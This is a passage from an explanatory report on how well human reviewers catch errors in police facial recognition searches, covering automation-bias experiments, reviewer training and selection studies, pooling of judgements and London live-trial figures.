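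New York's procedure uses an investigator, a peer reviewer and a supervisor, and it could fall anywhere in this range. At the invented rates, three independent reviewers would raise the share of correct leads to 94%, but the share would stay at 65% if the second and third reviewers followed the first.

The reviewers' results also depend on how often the software's top candidate is right. If the Detroit chief's figure referred to top candidates, it would suggest that only 4 of the 100 were right. In that case, 11% of the first reviewer's leads would be correct, and a second independent reviewer would raise that only to 25%.

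Keeping the first reviewer's opinion secret does not guarantee that the second reviewer's errors will be independent. Suppose that 18 of the 60 wrong candidates look so much like the suspect that every reviewer accepts them, and that every reviewer rejects the other 42. Each reviewer still accepts 30% of the wrong candidates overall, but a second reviewer removes none of the 18, even without knowing what the first decided. If the second reviewer also rejects 15% of the remaining right candidates, the share of leads that are correct falls from 65% to 62%.

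### Comparing faces when the answer is on the screen

Human reviewers of face searches are prone to repeating the software's errors because the lookalikes that the software ranks highly are also the people most likely to fool a human. This would happen even if the reviewers had no automation bias.

An officer who knows the system's answer has further reasons to repeat its mistake. The candidate's place at the top of the list and a high score suggest the match is right. A colleague's approval or the candidate's criminal record may add to that impression. The officer may then look for features that agree and explain away those that don't, for example by attributing a difference in the nose to the camera angle. This lowers the multiplier in the odds calculation towards 1.

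Green sees promise in asking people for a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion. This doesn't quite work for a face search, because the officer has nobody to compare with the probe image until the software returns a candidate. The officer could still write down the probe's distinctive features before opening the list, and then view the candidates in random order without their scores. A second reviewer could receive the same pair of pictures without the first verdict, mixed in with pairs the force knows show different people. The force could then also detect a reviewer who approves everything.

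These precautions limit the influence of the software's answer, but a reviewer may still confuse two strangers who look alike. Investigators can tell them apart only with corroborating evidence, and a witness's choice from a line-up built around the match may not provide it.

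## Experiments on people reviewing automated answers

Psychologists mostly show participants one pair of face photographs at a time, sometimes with a computer's verdict beside them, and ask whether both show the same person. The researchers know the right answer, so they can count how many of the computer's mistakes participants catch and how many of its correct answers they reject, counts that police records rarely allow.

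Even without a computer, people matching photographs of strangers' faces commonly get 10% to 20% of pairs wrong when the photographs are good, and more than 30% when they are closer to those in real cases, according to *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022).

### The person, the computer and the two together

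Carragher and Hancock ran five experiments with 608 adults in the UK, whom they recruited online and paid £2.50 each. Participants first decided, without help, whether each of 84 pairs of faces showed the same person, which half of them did. They then judged another 84 pairs, and this time some participants saw a verdict under the question, such as "Computer says: same", while a control group saw a message that the computer was offline. The instructions told participants to correct the computer when they thought it was wrong.

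The researchers simulated the computer. A real algorithm had judged all 168 pairs correctly, so they had to attach false verdicts to some of them. In the first four experiments, these were the pairs the algorithm had come closest to getting wrong.

| What participants knew about the computer | Computer alone | People alone | People shown the computer's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 97.6% of the time | 97.6% | 75.5% | 83.5% |
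| The same, plus a similarity score for each pair | 97.6% | 76.2% | 86.6% |
| Right 92.9% of the time | 92.9% | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| Right on "most" pairs | 92.9% | 74.3% | 81.2% |
| Right 54.8% of the time | 54.8% | 73.9% | 73.6% |
| Right on "most" pairs | 54.8% | 76.0% | 75.0% |
| Right 90.5% of the time; its errors were on pairs people find easy | 90.5% | 75.3% | 82.9% |
| Right 90.5% of the time; its errors were on pairs people find hard | 90.5% | 76.5% | 83.1% |

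A good computer improved people's accuracy by about 7 to 10 percentage points, but they never did as well as the computer alone. In the first row, participants made about 14 mistakes in 84 pairs and the computer made two, so at least about 12 of the participants' mistakes came from overruling a correct answer. They overruled it even though the researchers had told them its true accuracy.

Participants also missed errors that they should have caught. When the computer wrongly identified two strangers as the same person, accuracy on those pairs fell by about 15 points, compared with 3 points in the control group. That figure comes from only two pairs, but the same pattern appeared in the fifth experiment. There, one version of the computer made mistakes only on pairs that about nine in ten people or more had judged correctly without its help, and accuracy on those pairs still fell when its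 verdict was wrong.

Carragher and Hancock conclude that the human operator limits how well the human and the software perform together. This is a serious criticism of human review at automated passport gates, where the software could decide alone and make fewer mistakes. It is less serious for police searches, where the software only proposes candidates, many of them wrong because the person sought is not in the gallery. If the software decided alone, police would pursue whichever candidate it ranked first.

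The rows with the poor computer are therefore closer to police work. Participants were right about three-quarters of the time with a computer that was right just over half the time, and its bad advice did not make them measurably less accurate than they had been alone. This held even when they had been told only that it would be right on "most" pairs. People can apparently tell that advice is poor after dozens of chances, but an officer who reviews a search once a month gets much less practice.

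*Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) summarises an earlier experiment, *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (2024), in which people who tended to trust automation gained more from its help. Such trust helps when the computer is nearly always right, but in a search where most candidates are wrong, it would put more innocent people under suspicion.

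### How a verdict changes the judgement

Carragher and Hancock measured how often people were right. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, examined more closely how the verdict influenced them. They gave 376 paid volunteers in Maryland a paper booklet with 12 difficult pairs of faces, and excluded 33 people who misjudged two further pairs of celebrities. Participants rated each pair on a seven-point scale, from certain that the faces belonged to different people to certain that they belonged to the same person.

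One group saw only the faces. The others also saw a label with each pair, either "same person" or "different people". Some of them read in the booklet that the labels came from a computer, and others that they came from a human. The booklet had two versions with opposite labels, so each pair had the wrong label for half of these participants.

| Label beside the faces | Same-person pairs that people accepted | Different-person pairs that people wrongly accepted |
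|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% |

These figures can be used in the odds calculation for a further check. Without a label, a reviewer's acceptance multiplies the odds that a candidate is right by 70/19, or about 3.7. With a "same person" label, it multiplies them by 72/25, or about 2.9. Reviewing a face search is always similar to reviewing with the label, because the software has already put the candidate forward. Reviewers would accept about 15 of 60 wrong candidates with the label, compared with about 11 without it.

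The drop in the multiplier is uncertain because the margins of error overlap. Howard and colleagues interpret the results with signal detection theory, which distinguishes between people's ability to tell two kinds of case apart and the amount of evidence they require before choosing one. They found no reliable change in people's ability to tell the faces apart, but the label changed how much likeness people required before answering "same".

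The right remedy depends on why labels influence reviewers. Fysh and Bindemann, who had run a similar experiment in 2018, suspected that labels drew attention away from the faces. If so, a force could tell its reviewers to look more carefully. If labels instead lead reviewers to accept weaker evidence, looking more carefully may do little, and the force would do better to hide the labels.

The influence was real but modest, with an average shift of 0.39 of a step across all 12 pairs. The shift was statistically clear for six of them. Howard and colleagues describe the influence as a full step, which applies to the middle of the scale, where people are unsure. That larger figure may be more relevant to police, because a reviewer with a poor CCTV still is likely to be in the middle of the scale.

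A verdict from another person had almost exactly the same effect as one from a computer, even though 18% of those asked distrusted other people's ability to identify somebody and only 8% distrusted computers'. A peer reviewer in New York who knows that a colleague has approved a match is probably influenced by the colleague as much as the colleague was by the software. Howard and colleagues also cite work by Dowsett and Burton on people judging faces in pairs. The pairs were limited by the ability of their better member, or did worse than they would have if the two people's errors had been independent.

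Curley, Breese and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of a more impressive human source in *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*. Their 195 participants watched 36 five-second, CCTV-style videos of somebody walking down a corridor. After most videos, a message said that a "super-recogniser", a person with exceptional ability to recognise faces, had decided that the next photograph did or did not show the same person. Participants then saw the photograph and gave their own answer.

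When the photograph showed somebody else, participants were right 76% of the time after a false "match" message and 79% with no message. That difference could easily be due to chance. A false "no match" message had a larger effect, lowering accuracy from 82% to 76% when the photograph did show the right person. The study therefore gives better evidence that a colleague's opinion makes people miss a suspect than that it makes them accuse an innocent person. It also tested memory of a face that had left the screen, whereas police reviewers normally have both pictures in front of them.

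Several conditions seem to make automated labels more influential. In Fysh and Bindemann's experiment, 60% of the labels were right, 20% were wrong and the rest said "unresolved". People followed them even when told to ignore them. Kokje and colleagues report that a run of correct labels with feedback led to more mistakes when wrong labels appeared later. *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* (2024) cites another team's finding that the bias was stronger when the faces wore masks. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025) identifies time pressure as another such condition. An officer at a live camera can face all of these at once, with a few seconds to judge a passer-by in a scarf after a morning of correct alerts.

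### Candidate lists, scores and criminal records

A retrospective search is harder than judging one pair, because the reviewer has to choose among several lookalikes and may need to reject them all. White and colleagues tested this in 2015 with a commercial algorithm that picked the eight most similar faces from a database of millions. According to Carragher and Hancock's summary, participants found the right adult in only 44% of the lists that included that person. When the right person was missing, participants correctly rejected the whole list about 45% of the time. Passport officers who used such software at work also made errors on more than half the lists.

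Reviewers named a stranger from about 55% of the lists that held only strangers. In the earlier example of 1,000 British searches at a threshold of 0.75, about 105 lists contained only the wrong people, and reviewers with this error rate would pick somebody from about 58 of them. The actual number could be quite different, since British forces use other software and set a minimum score. But human review does not guarantee that nobody will be picked from a list of wrong people. Heyer and colleagues found in 2018 that longer lists led to more errors by both professionals and novices.

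The order of the list also affects examiners' decisions, at least for fingerprints. Fingerprint search systems work much like facial recognition. They compare a print from a crime scene with a database and rank the most similar ones. Dror and colleagues (2012) shuffled the results of such searches before giving them to examiners. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, report that examiners spent longer on whichever print was at the top and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was one.

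This is unusually good evidence, because the examiners were professionals doing a familiar task and the position of each print was random. It also suggests that examiners may overlook the right print if they give less time to those further down the list, an error that a count of false matches would not include. The findings may not apply equally to faces, because people have a lifetime of practice with them and might be more confident in disagreeing with a ranking.

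Stewart and Kukucka tested whether something similar happens with faces. They asked 149 American adults to act as examiners in two simulated searches. Each search had a picture of a suspect from a real surveillance camera and pictures of three candidates, whom the researchers had found online and presumed innocent. Participants rated how much each candidate resembled the suspect, from 1 to 7, and then named one as the culprit or chose "none of them".

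In one search, every candidate came with a "biometric confidence score" unrelated to the face. In the other, the screen showed a random biographical detail for each candidate. One man was listed as having convictions for similar crimes, another as already being in prison when this crime took place, and another as having served in the US Coast Guard.

| Information beside the candidate | Average likeness, from 1 to 7 | Share of accusations |
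|---|---|---|
| Score of 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| Score of 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| Score of 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |
| Convictions for similar crimes | 3.53 | 51.2% |
| In prison at the time of the crime | 3.22 | 26.2% |
| Served in the Coast Guard | 3.14 | 22.6% |

The scores changed how similar the faces looked to people, but not whom they accused. The candidate with the top score was also always first on the page, yet was not accused more often. This is somewhat reassuring about scores, though all three were high and the gap between 98 and 84 may have seemed unimportant.

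A criminal record had the opposite pattern. Its effect on perceived likeness was small and statistically doubtful, but the man with previous convictions received about half of the accusations, twice as many as either of the others. Police face a similar problem whenever a gallery consists of arrest photographs and the software displays the person's history. The result also fits the Dutch experiment described earlier, in which officers trusted advice more when it matched their professional instinct.

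In that search, 22 of the 84 people who accused somebody chose the man in prison, although the dates on the screen gave him a perfect alibi. Stewart and Kukucka suspect that participants noticed the word "incarcerated" and missed the dates. That is plausible, because only 21 of the 149 participants passed the attention check that the researchers had planned to use to exclude people. Careless volunteers don't represent detectives well, but the result is still a reason not to assume that reviewers will use contrary evidence just because it is available.

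Race also complicates the comparison between scores and biographies. All the faces in the search with scores were white and all those in the search with biographies were Black, while most participants were white. People find faces of another race harder to tell apart, and difficult judgements are easier to sway, so the stronger effect of the criminal record might be partly due to the race of the faces.

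Other experiments also suggest that a similarity score adds little to a verdict alone. Carragher and Hancock's participants did slightly better when they saw a score as well, but the difference between the two experiments was not statistically significant. Kokje and colleagues describe a later study that also found no gain in accuracy from similarity ratings, although verdicts alone biased people more. Showing a score may be harmless or mildly useful, but these results give police no good reason to expect it to help reviewers spot false matches.

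### The mistakes that real software makes

In most of these experiments, the researchers chose which answers would be wrong, whereas real software fails on particular pairs of faces. In 2020, Howard and colleagues called for tests with genuine software errors, and two of them later helped to run one.

Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, ran four commercial algorithms on passport-style photographs of about 2,000 people, which gave almost nine million comparisons. They then looked for pairs of strangers that each algorithm would have declared to be the same person. The pairs came from three bands of difficulty. The loosest band covered thresholds that produce one false match in every 1,000 to 10,000 comparisons, and the strictest covered thresholds that produce one in every 100,000 to one million.

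Each of 801 untrained volunteers judged 12 pairs, nine of two different people and three of the same person. They did not see the software's verdict or score, so the experiment measured whether people can recognise the software's mistakes without the influence of automation bias.

Reviewers could catch some of the false matches, but they did worse on pairs from stricter settings. A high threshold removes the false matches that are easy to see and leaves the closest lookalikes, who fool people as well. Carragher and Hancock had found only a weak link between how alike an algorithm rated two strangers and how often people confused them (a correlation of 0.27, where 1 would be a perfect link). This was encouraging because it suggested that people and software make different mistakes, but their algorithm had made no mistakes on those faces. The overlap between human and software mistakes looks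 more troublesome when people are tested on pairs the software actually got wrong.

A strict threshold is still worth having. If, to take an invented example, it cut false matches from 100 to 10 while the share that reviewers catch fell from 70% to 40%, the number of innocent people still wrongly matched after review would drop from 30 to six. The threshold would prevent 90 false matches and the reviewers would catch four, so a force that advertised its human check as the main protection would be wrong.

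Reviewers also caught more of some algorithms' mistakes than others', even though the four products performed similarly on their own. A buyer who compares only the software's accuracy would miss this difference, which supports Green's proposal that agencies test people and software together before adopting a tool. Edakoth and colleagues used the highest-scoring pairs in each band, so people would probably do somewhat better on a typical false match, but the photographs were much clearer than most pictures from a crime.

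Kokje and colleagues also used an algorithm's own errors, and tested whether a warning about its accuracy would make people more careful. In their first experiment, 94 students at German universities judged 192 pairs of faces in four blocks. One block had no computer advice. In the others, the students saw the system described on screen as 95% accurate, 70% accurate or of unknown accuracy, although the same algorithm supplied all the advice and was right about 93% of the time.

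Students resisted more of the system's wrong answers when they believed it was 70% accurate than when they believed it was 95% accurate. With the lower figure, their odds of a correct judgement were about 44% higher when the advice was wrong, but 17% lower when it was right. The advice was usually right, so these effects nearly cancelled out in overall accuracy. The estimate for wrong advice is based on only 14 pairs.

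A warning of this kind looks more useful for police searches, where wrong candidates are common. A force could display beside every list how often its top candidate turns out to be wrong. It would lose some correct matches, and it would first have to follow up the searches that led to no arrest to work out the figure.

### Volunteers, professionals and the rate of error

How often the machine is wrong varies enormously between the experiments.

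| Experiment | Reviewers | Wrong verdicts or candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Carragher and Hancock, most accurate computer | Online volunteers | 2 in 84 |
| Kokje and colleagues | Students | About 7% |
| Howard and colleagues | Paid volunteers | Half |
| Stewart and Kukucka | Online volunteers | All |

Only about one in 200 of the Metropolitan Police's live alerts mentioned earlier was false. An officer could work through hundreds of alerts without meeting a false one, unlike a participant in an experiment where every second label is wrong. Fysh and Bindemann found that correct answers lead people to rely on the system, which suggests that most laboratory tests understate the problem for live cameras. *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* reports that automated help made people better at spotting rare mismatches but could also bias them.

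For retrospective searches, laboratory experiments may instead overstate the bias, because a reviewer who regularly sees wrong candidate matches has reason to stay sceptical. Police forces do not publish how often their candidate matches are wrong, so nobody can say which effect is larger.

Wrong answers had no consequences for the volunteers, and Carragher and Hancock accept that people doing an online task for a small payment may take it less seriously than officers would. Forensic examiners also tend to be more cautious than novices, according to Stewart and Kukucka, which should protect some innocent people.

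Experience does not seem to remove the influence of outside information. Stewart and Kukucka cite a 2006 study in which fingerprint examiners reversed 17% of their own earlier judgements after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. In another study, misleading information affected experienced crime scene investigators as much as students. These professionals worked with fingerprints and mock crime scenes, so the size of the effect on police face reviewers is unknown.

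Participants in the face experiments could also use only what was on the screen or page, whereas a police force that requires corroborating evidence has another chance to find the error.

### Asking for the judgement first

In Carragher and Hancock's experiments, people saw the computer's answer before giving their own, and people and computer together did worse than the computer alone. Phillips and colleagues (2018) compared forensic face examiners with algorithms and got a better result by combining their separate judgements. Intagliata reported in Scientific American (*Computers Go Head-to-Head with Humans on Face Recognition*) that the best algorithm was about as good as the best examiners, and that combining human and machine was better still.

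In the method researchers call fusion, the examiner rates a pair of faces without seeing the algorithm's score, and somebody else takes a weighted average of the two. Suppose both use a scale from −3 (certainly different) to +3 (certainly the same). The software gives +2 and the examiner, who has noticed a difference in the ears, gives −3. With equal weights the average is −0.5, so the answer is "different". If the examiner had seen the +2 first and softened the rating to −1, the average would have been +0.5 and the answer "same", because the software's score would have counted twice, once directly and once through its influence on the examiner.

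The contrast with Carragher and Hancock is suggestive, but it isn't a fair test of the two procedures because the studies used different people, photographs and algorithms. Carragher and Hancock leave the question of whether fusion would improve human oversight to future research. The software has also improved since 2018, so people may now have little to add on clear photographs. Software is weaker on poor images, but people also find those hardest.

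Fusion suits a passport gate better than a police search. At the gate, the traveller has chosen which passport to present, so the software's score adds new information about the pair. In a search, the software has already used its scores to select the candidates, so they all score fairly high, and averaging those scores in again will do less to separate the right person from the lookalikes. At that point, the force most needs an opinion that the software has not influenced.

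Besides the random order and hidden scores discussed earlier, Stewart and Kukucka would leave out criminal records, show the candidates one at a time and remind the reviewer that the right person may not be among them. The reviewer would see the score only after recording a decision, and the force would record any change to that decision. The force could then use the information in the score, which it would lose if reviewers never saw it, and measure how often seeing the score changes a decision.

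They also propose putting known wrong answers into the candidate list, such as lookalikes who died before the crime. Police do something similar in a traditional line-up, where a witness who picks one of the volunteers has certainly made a mistake. On an ordinary candidate list, every face belongs to a potential suspect, so a wrong choice looks like a right one until somebody investigates. With a few impossible candidates on each list, a force could estimate its reviewers' error rate from everyday casework instead of relying on experiments with students.

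## Tests of whether training and selection make better reviewers

Police forces that promise human review often promise trained reviewers. In POGO's *Facial Recognition Surveillance Doesn't Necessarily Make You Safer*, an article from an American watchdog group, a former homicide detective warns that giving facial recognition to every officer instead of trained specialists can remove "a vital layer of skepticism". That is plausible, but much depends on the training, since a "trained" officer may have taken a one-hour online module or spent years learning from senior colleagues.

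Researchers use the term facial reviewers for people who compare faces quickly as part of a wider job, usually after a short course. Facial examiners are specialists who compare faces slowly, feature by feature, often for a court. Their training can last several years, according to *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?* (2026). Super-recognisers rely on natural ability, and employers find them by testing. A detective who looks over a candidate match, or an officer who checks a live alert, is probably most like a facial reviewer.

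### Years of practice

Passport officers compare strangers' faces for a living, so they should be good at it if practice helps. *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) describes a mock identity check at the Sydney passport office. Students walked up to the desks of 30 officers, and the officers had ten seconds to compare each student with a photograph on a screen. Half the time, the photograph showed a different student who looked similar.

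The officers rejected 6% of the genuine photographs and accepted 14% of the false ones. Real impostors are probably harder to spot than the ones in this test, because the researchers had taken the photographs only days earlier and had to choose each lookalike from a small, varied group of students.

Officers in the study had served for more than eight years on average, but those with longer service were no more accurate. Nearly all had taken a short course in comparing faces feature by feature. On a standard test of 40 pairs of faces, the officers scored 79%, compared with 81% for the general population.

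White and colleagues suggest that practice doesn't help because officers rarely find out whether they were right. An officer who accepts an impostor's passport application normally doesn't learn of the mistake. Police get some feedback, for instance when a suspect turns out to have an alibi, but a reviewer who rejects a correct match may never find out.

### Reviewers and examiners on the same lists

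The candidate-list error rates mentioned earlier come from *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015), whose second experiment compared people with different amounts of training. Participants had 18 seconds for each list of eight passport photographs, and the right person was on half of the 180 lists. The software was an older product from Cognitec, which also supplies the algorithm for the Police National Database.

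Untrained students and members of the public gave the right answer for 47.6% of the lists. The 24 passport reviewers were right for 48.1%, although they checked about 60 such lists a day at work. Seven specialist examiners were right for 69.1%.

The examiners chose a wrong face, an error that puts innocent people under suspicion, much less often than the others did. They were about as likely as the others to say that the right person was missing when that person was on the list. When the list didn't include the right person, their error rate was about 25 percentage points lower. In the earlier example of 1,000 British searches, about 105 lists didn't include the right person, so an improvement of that size would prevent about 26 wrong choices.

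Only seven examiners were tested, so their true advantage could be quite different than measured. They also got nearly a third of the lists wrong, even though the passport photographs they used were much clearer than most pictures from a crime.

### Courses tested before and after

The examiners also had mentors and long practice, so their results do not show that a course would make other people good reviewers. Towler, Kemp and colleagues tested courses directly in *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?* (2019). They first examined the materials of eleven courses, mostly from police, border, passport and intelligence agencies in Australia, Finland, the UK and the US.

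Most of the courses lasted a day or less. All taught the anatomy of the face, told trainees to compare individual features and included exercises with feedback. Most also explained how lighting or distance from the camera can change how a face looks. Fewer than half told trainees that comparing strangers' faces is difficult, and only two mentioned research on how often people get it wrong.

The researchers then tested people's accuracy before and after four of the courses, alongside comparison groups who had not taken them.

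| Course | People tested | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Two online courses, one hour each | 60 students | None detected |
| Half a day, in person | 204 Australian government staff | None detected |
| Three days, in person | 32 British police officers and civilian staff | Small gains on clear photographs, none on pictures like those in casework |

After the three-day course, the police trainees scored 93% on a test that used clear studio photographs. The force also supplied a harder test, which paired good photographs with poorer ones such as CCTV stills. Trainees scored 72% on it after the course, and students who had not taken the course scored 71%.

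The harder test is the better guide to police work. Towler and colleagues suggest that poor pictures may not contain enough detail for a feature-by-feature comparison to help. The trainees took the tests the day after the course ended, so the study could have missed improvement that came with later practice. The group was also small, but the result gives little support for relying on such a course to catch wrong matches from CCTV.

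Trainees were poor judges of their own progress. After the half-day course, 93% thought they had become more accurate, compared with 31% of people who took an unrelated course. In UNSW's *The six-minute training hack that can improve face recognition skills* (2021), Alice Towler therefore warns against relying on trainees' testimonials to promote a course. Unjustified confidence could also make an officer less willing to look for corroboration, although the study did not test this.

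### Six minutes on ears and scars

One short course, tested in *Diagnostic Feature Training Improves Face Matching Accuracy* (Towler, Keshwa and colleagues, 2021), has done better. It was based on the features that help examiners most. In earlier research, examiners' similarity ratings for ears and facial marks had best predicted whether two faces belonged to the same person. Novices relied more on the eyes and face shape.

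The researchers put the examiners' approach into slides that took about six minutes to read. They gave the slides to 20 students. Another 20 learned to rely on the mouth and face shape, and 20 more read about resolving conflicts. Everyone judged 84 pairs of faces before the training and another 84 afterwards.

Only the students who learned about ears and facial marks improved. Their average score rose from 0.83 to 0.88, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. The score is the probability that a student will rate a random pair of images showing the same person as more likely to match than a random pair showing two different people. Most of the gain came from students who had started with low scores.

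The trained group finished only slightly above 0.87, the score at which the untrained students who read about conflict resolution had started. The gain remained after the researchers adjusted for different starting scores, but groups of 20 are too small to establish its size precisely.

Carragher, Towler and colleagues (2022), in *Masked face identification is improved by diagnostic feature training*, tested the same slides with 90 adults, using faces partly covered by masks. Accuracy rose from 72.2% to 75.8% among those who took the course and barely changed among the others. But the difference between the groups' gains was not statistically significant on the main measure the researchers had chosen in advance.

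The masked-face study also shows why police should not judge a course by overall accuracy, which can rise solely because trainees recognise more of the right candidates. Across both groups, people became readier to answer "same person" as the session went on, and their accuracy on pairs showing different people fell from 78.5% to 74.9%. The course did not reliably prevent this. A force that wants to protect innocent people would need to know how many wrong candidates its trainees accept.

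Police could try such a cheap course with little risk, as long as they test the results. The course is less likely to help with a blurred still or a suspect whose hair covers their ears, because Towler and colleagues found the largest benefit when the ears and facial marks were clearly visible. Carragher and colleagues did not establish how long the improvement lasts.

### Choosing people by test

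The differences between individuals are far larger than the effect of any of these courses. In the Sydney tests, some passport officers were right every time, while others scored below 70% on a test where guessing would have given 50%. Officers who did well on the standard test also tended to catch more of the false photographs at their desks, so a short test can give an employer some idea of who will be good at the job.

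*Selecting police super-recognisers* (Dunn, Towler and colleagues, 2023) describes how the New South Wales Police Force looked for officers with exceptional skill at recognising faces. About 1,600 officers took three face tests on their work computers. As a group, they were no better than the public on two of the tests but did better on the third. This is further reason not to treat police status as evidence of skill with faces.

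The researchers compared two rules for choosing the best officers. The looser rule required an officer's average across the three tests to be at least 1.7 standard deviations above the public's, a level that roughly the top 5% of people would reach on a single test. The stricter rule required that level on every test, and only 15 of the 1,600 officers met it.

In later testing, officers chosen under the looser rule judged 65% of candidate lists correctly, and those who met the stricter rule judged 73% correctly. Both groups' results were statistically similar to those of specialist examiners. A force could therefore use a few online tests to find reviewers of about that standard, without waiting for years of training, but even officers who met the stricter rule got more than a quarter of the lists wrong.

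Ramon and Vowels (2026), in *Demonstrating the Super-Recognizer advantage for law enforcement*, tested selection with real police images. They invited all of Berlin's nearly 18,000 police officers, of whom 270 completed three laboratory tests and five tests made from police material. The 68 officers who qualified as super-recognisers on the laboratory tests did better, on average, on all five police tests.

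The wrong options in the Berlin police tests were faces that a recognition algorithm had confused with the person sought. Edakoth and colleagues found that ordinary people struggle to reject the closest lookalikes that software returns. The Berlin results suggest that a police force can find people who are better at rejecting them, though software from another company may make different mistakes.

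The laboratory tests also missed some officers who did very well with police images, so Ramon and Vowels recommend tests designed for particular police jobs. Ramon has an interest in that conclusion because she helped to develop the Berlin test and advises the force. The advice is still sensible, because an officer who is good at searching a crowd may not be the best person to compare two stills.

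The Berlin volunteers were probably better than average, since they chose to complete a long series of tests. Neither police study counted how many wrong leads its super-recognisers stopped in casework.

### Natural ability or apprenticeship

Examiners and super-recognisers can be equally accurate but make decisions differently. According to *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, super-recognisers decide quickly and confidently and lean towards answering "same person", while examiners are slower and more careful and don't lean towards either answer. In *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022) also found that examiners agreed with one another more and used the uncertain answers on a seven-point scale more often.

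A tendency to answer "same person" is a problem in police searches, where many candidates are not the person sought. Super-recognisers may also be swayed by outside pressure, such as knowing that the crime was serious or that a colleague has already accepted the match. Curley and colleagues knew of no earlier research on whether such information biases super-recognisers. The precautions described earlier, such as hiding colleagues' opinions, would still make sense for them.

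It is unclear how much of the examiners' skill comes from their training. *Facial feature prioritization by forensic specialists* (2026) cites research that attributes their skill to rigorous training and professional experience, "rather than innate ability alone". Towler and colleagues, who studied professional courses, point out that examiners may have been talented or unusually motivated before they started. Examiners may also have learned more from mentors and feedback than from formal courses.

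Examiners lose less accuracy than other people when photographs are turned upside down, which suggests that they rely more on separate features than on the face as a whole. This seemed a good reason to credit training, but it isn't proof of long training, because Dunn and colleagues found the same pattern in the Australian super-recognisers, whom the force had picked for natural ability, when they had 30 seconds to study the faces. The three-day police course did not produce the pattern.

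Researchers could better judge whether training improves examiners by testing them before their apprenticeship and again over several years. Until then, a force can reasonably hire a proven examiner, but it cannot assume that several years of training would make anyone equally good.

### Pooling several judgements

Forces can also combine the judgements of several reviewers. If three reviewers each judge 75% of face pairs correctly, and their errors are independent, a majority vote would be right about 84% of the time. All three would be right about 42% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75), and exactly two would be right about another 42% of the time.

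The voting rule matters as well as the number of reviewers. The table uses the earlier invented example of 40 right and 60 wrong candidates, with three independent reviewers whose success rates are the same as before.

| Rule for accepting a candidate | Right candidates accepted | Wrong candidates accepted | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 34 | 18 | 65% |
| At least two of three agree | 37.6 | 13.0 | 74% |
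| All three agree | 24.6 | 1.6 | 94% |

A majority vote makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single reviewer. Requiring everyone to agree protects innocent people much better, but the force loses about 15 of the 40 correct candidates. A chain of approvals like New York's is closer to the unanimous rule, since any reviewer can presumably stop a match. These gains shrink if the same lookalikes fool all three reviewers or if the reviewers know one another's answers.

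Towler and colleagues cite research in which combining several people's judgements substantially improved accuracy, and they recommend doing this instead of relying on training courses. Discussion seems to help less. In research that Carragher and colleagues summarise, working in pairs helped only the weakest performers, and only slightly.

A force with one reviewer on duty could ask that person to judge the same pair of faces more than once. *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad* (2026) reports that combining repeated decisions by one observer improves face matching. This should remove some careless errors, but it can't help much when the reviewer mistakes two similar faces for the same person every time.

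### What a training requirement can do

Police training is usually much closer to the short courses than to an examiner's apprenticeship. *When experience does not promote expertise* (2021) reports that courses for facial reviewers typically last between one hour and five days, and that organisations sometimes keep the details of their training private. Training can vary even within one operation. *UK Report on Facial Recognition AGAIN notes need for trained human operators*, which reproduces part of a British Journal of Criminology article, describes live facial recognition operators, many of whom had received "formal or informal training".

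The main international guidelines come from the Facial Identification Scientific Working Group, whose members include the FBI and the Metropolitan Police. The guidelines recommend teaching how to compare faces, how search software works and what the law requires. Towler and colleagues reviewed them and found that they cite no research showing that the recommended training works.

The same researchers report that many organisations treat attending a course as evidence of competence. Staff who took any of the four courses in the study were then qualified to make identification decisions for their employer. A pass mark could considerably change who qualifies. If the British force had required 80% on its own casework test, the average trainee would have failed. Maryland law does not require a pass mark for the state's annual course.

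Short courses are better suited to teaching facts and rules. An hour is enough to explain that a match is only a lead, that the right person may not be in the gallery and that a line-up built around a match may not corroborate it. A written test can show whether officers understand this, and supervisors can check case files to see whether they apply it. The course experiments measured only how well people compared faces, so they are not evidence for or against this use of training.

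A course certificate alone is not good evidence that an officer can spot a wrong match. To find out, a force would need to test its reviewers on pictures like those in its own cases, including candidate lists without the right person, and to keep testing them after they qualify. White and colleagues suggest building such tests into the search software and slipping known matches into everyday candidate lists. The force could then measure how often its reviewers miss the right person, which it can seldom learn from ordinary casework.

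## Observation of officers using live alerts and risk scores

An officer on the street has less time to compare faces than a reviewer in a laboratory test, and must also decide whether to stop someone who is about to disappear into a crowd. *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (Fussey and Murray, 2019) describes what officers did in that position. Researchers sat in the police control rooms during six days of live facial recognition trials between June 2018 and February 2019, talked to the officers outside and attended their briefings.

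The software sent an alert when a passer-by scored at least 0.55 against a face on the watchlist. Officers in the control room compared the two pictures and judged whether the match was probably correct. If they accepted it, they radioed a description to nearby colleagues, who stopped the person and checked their identity, usually from a document and sometimes with a mobile fingerprint scanner.

| Place (two days each) | Alerts | Rejected by officers | Person lost in the crowd | Wrong person stopped | Right person stopped |
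|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratford | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Soho | 14 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Romford | 23 | 8 | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| Total | 42 | 16 | 4 | 14 | 8 |

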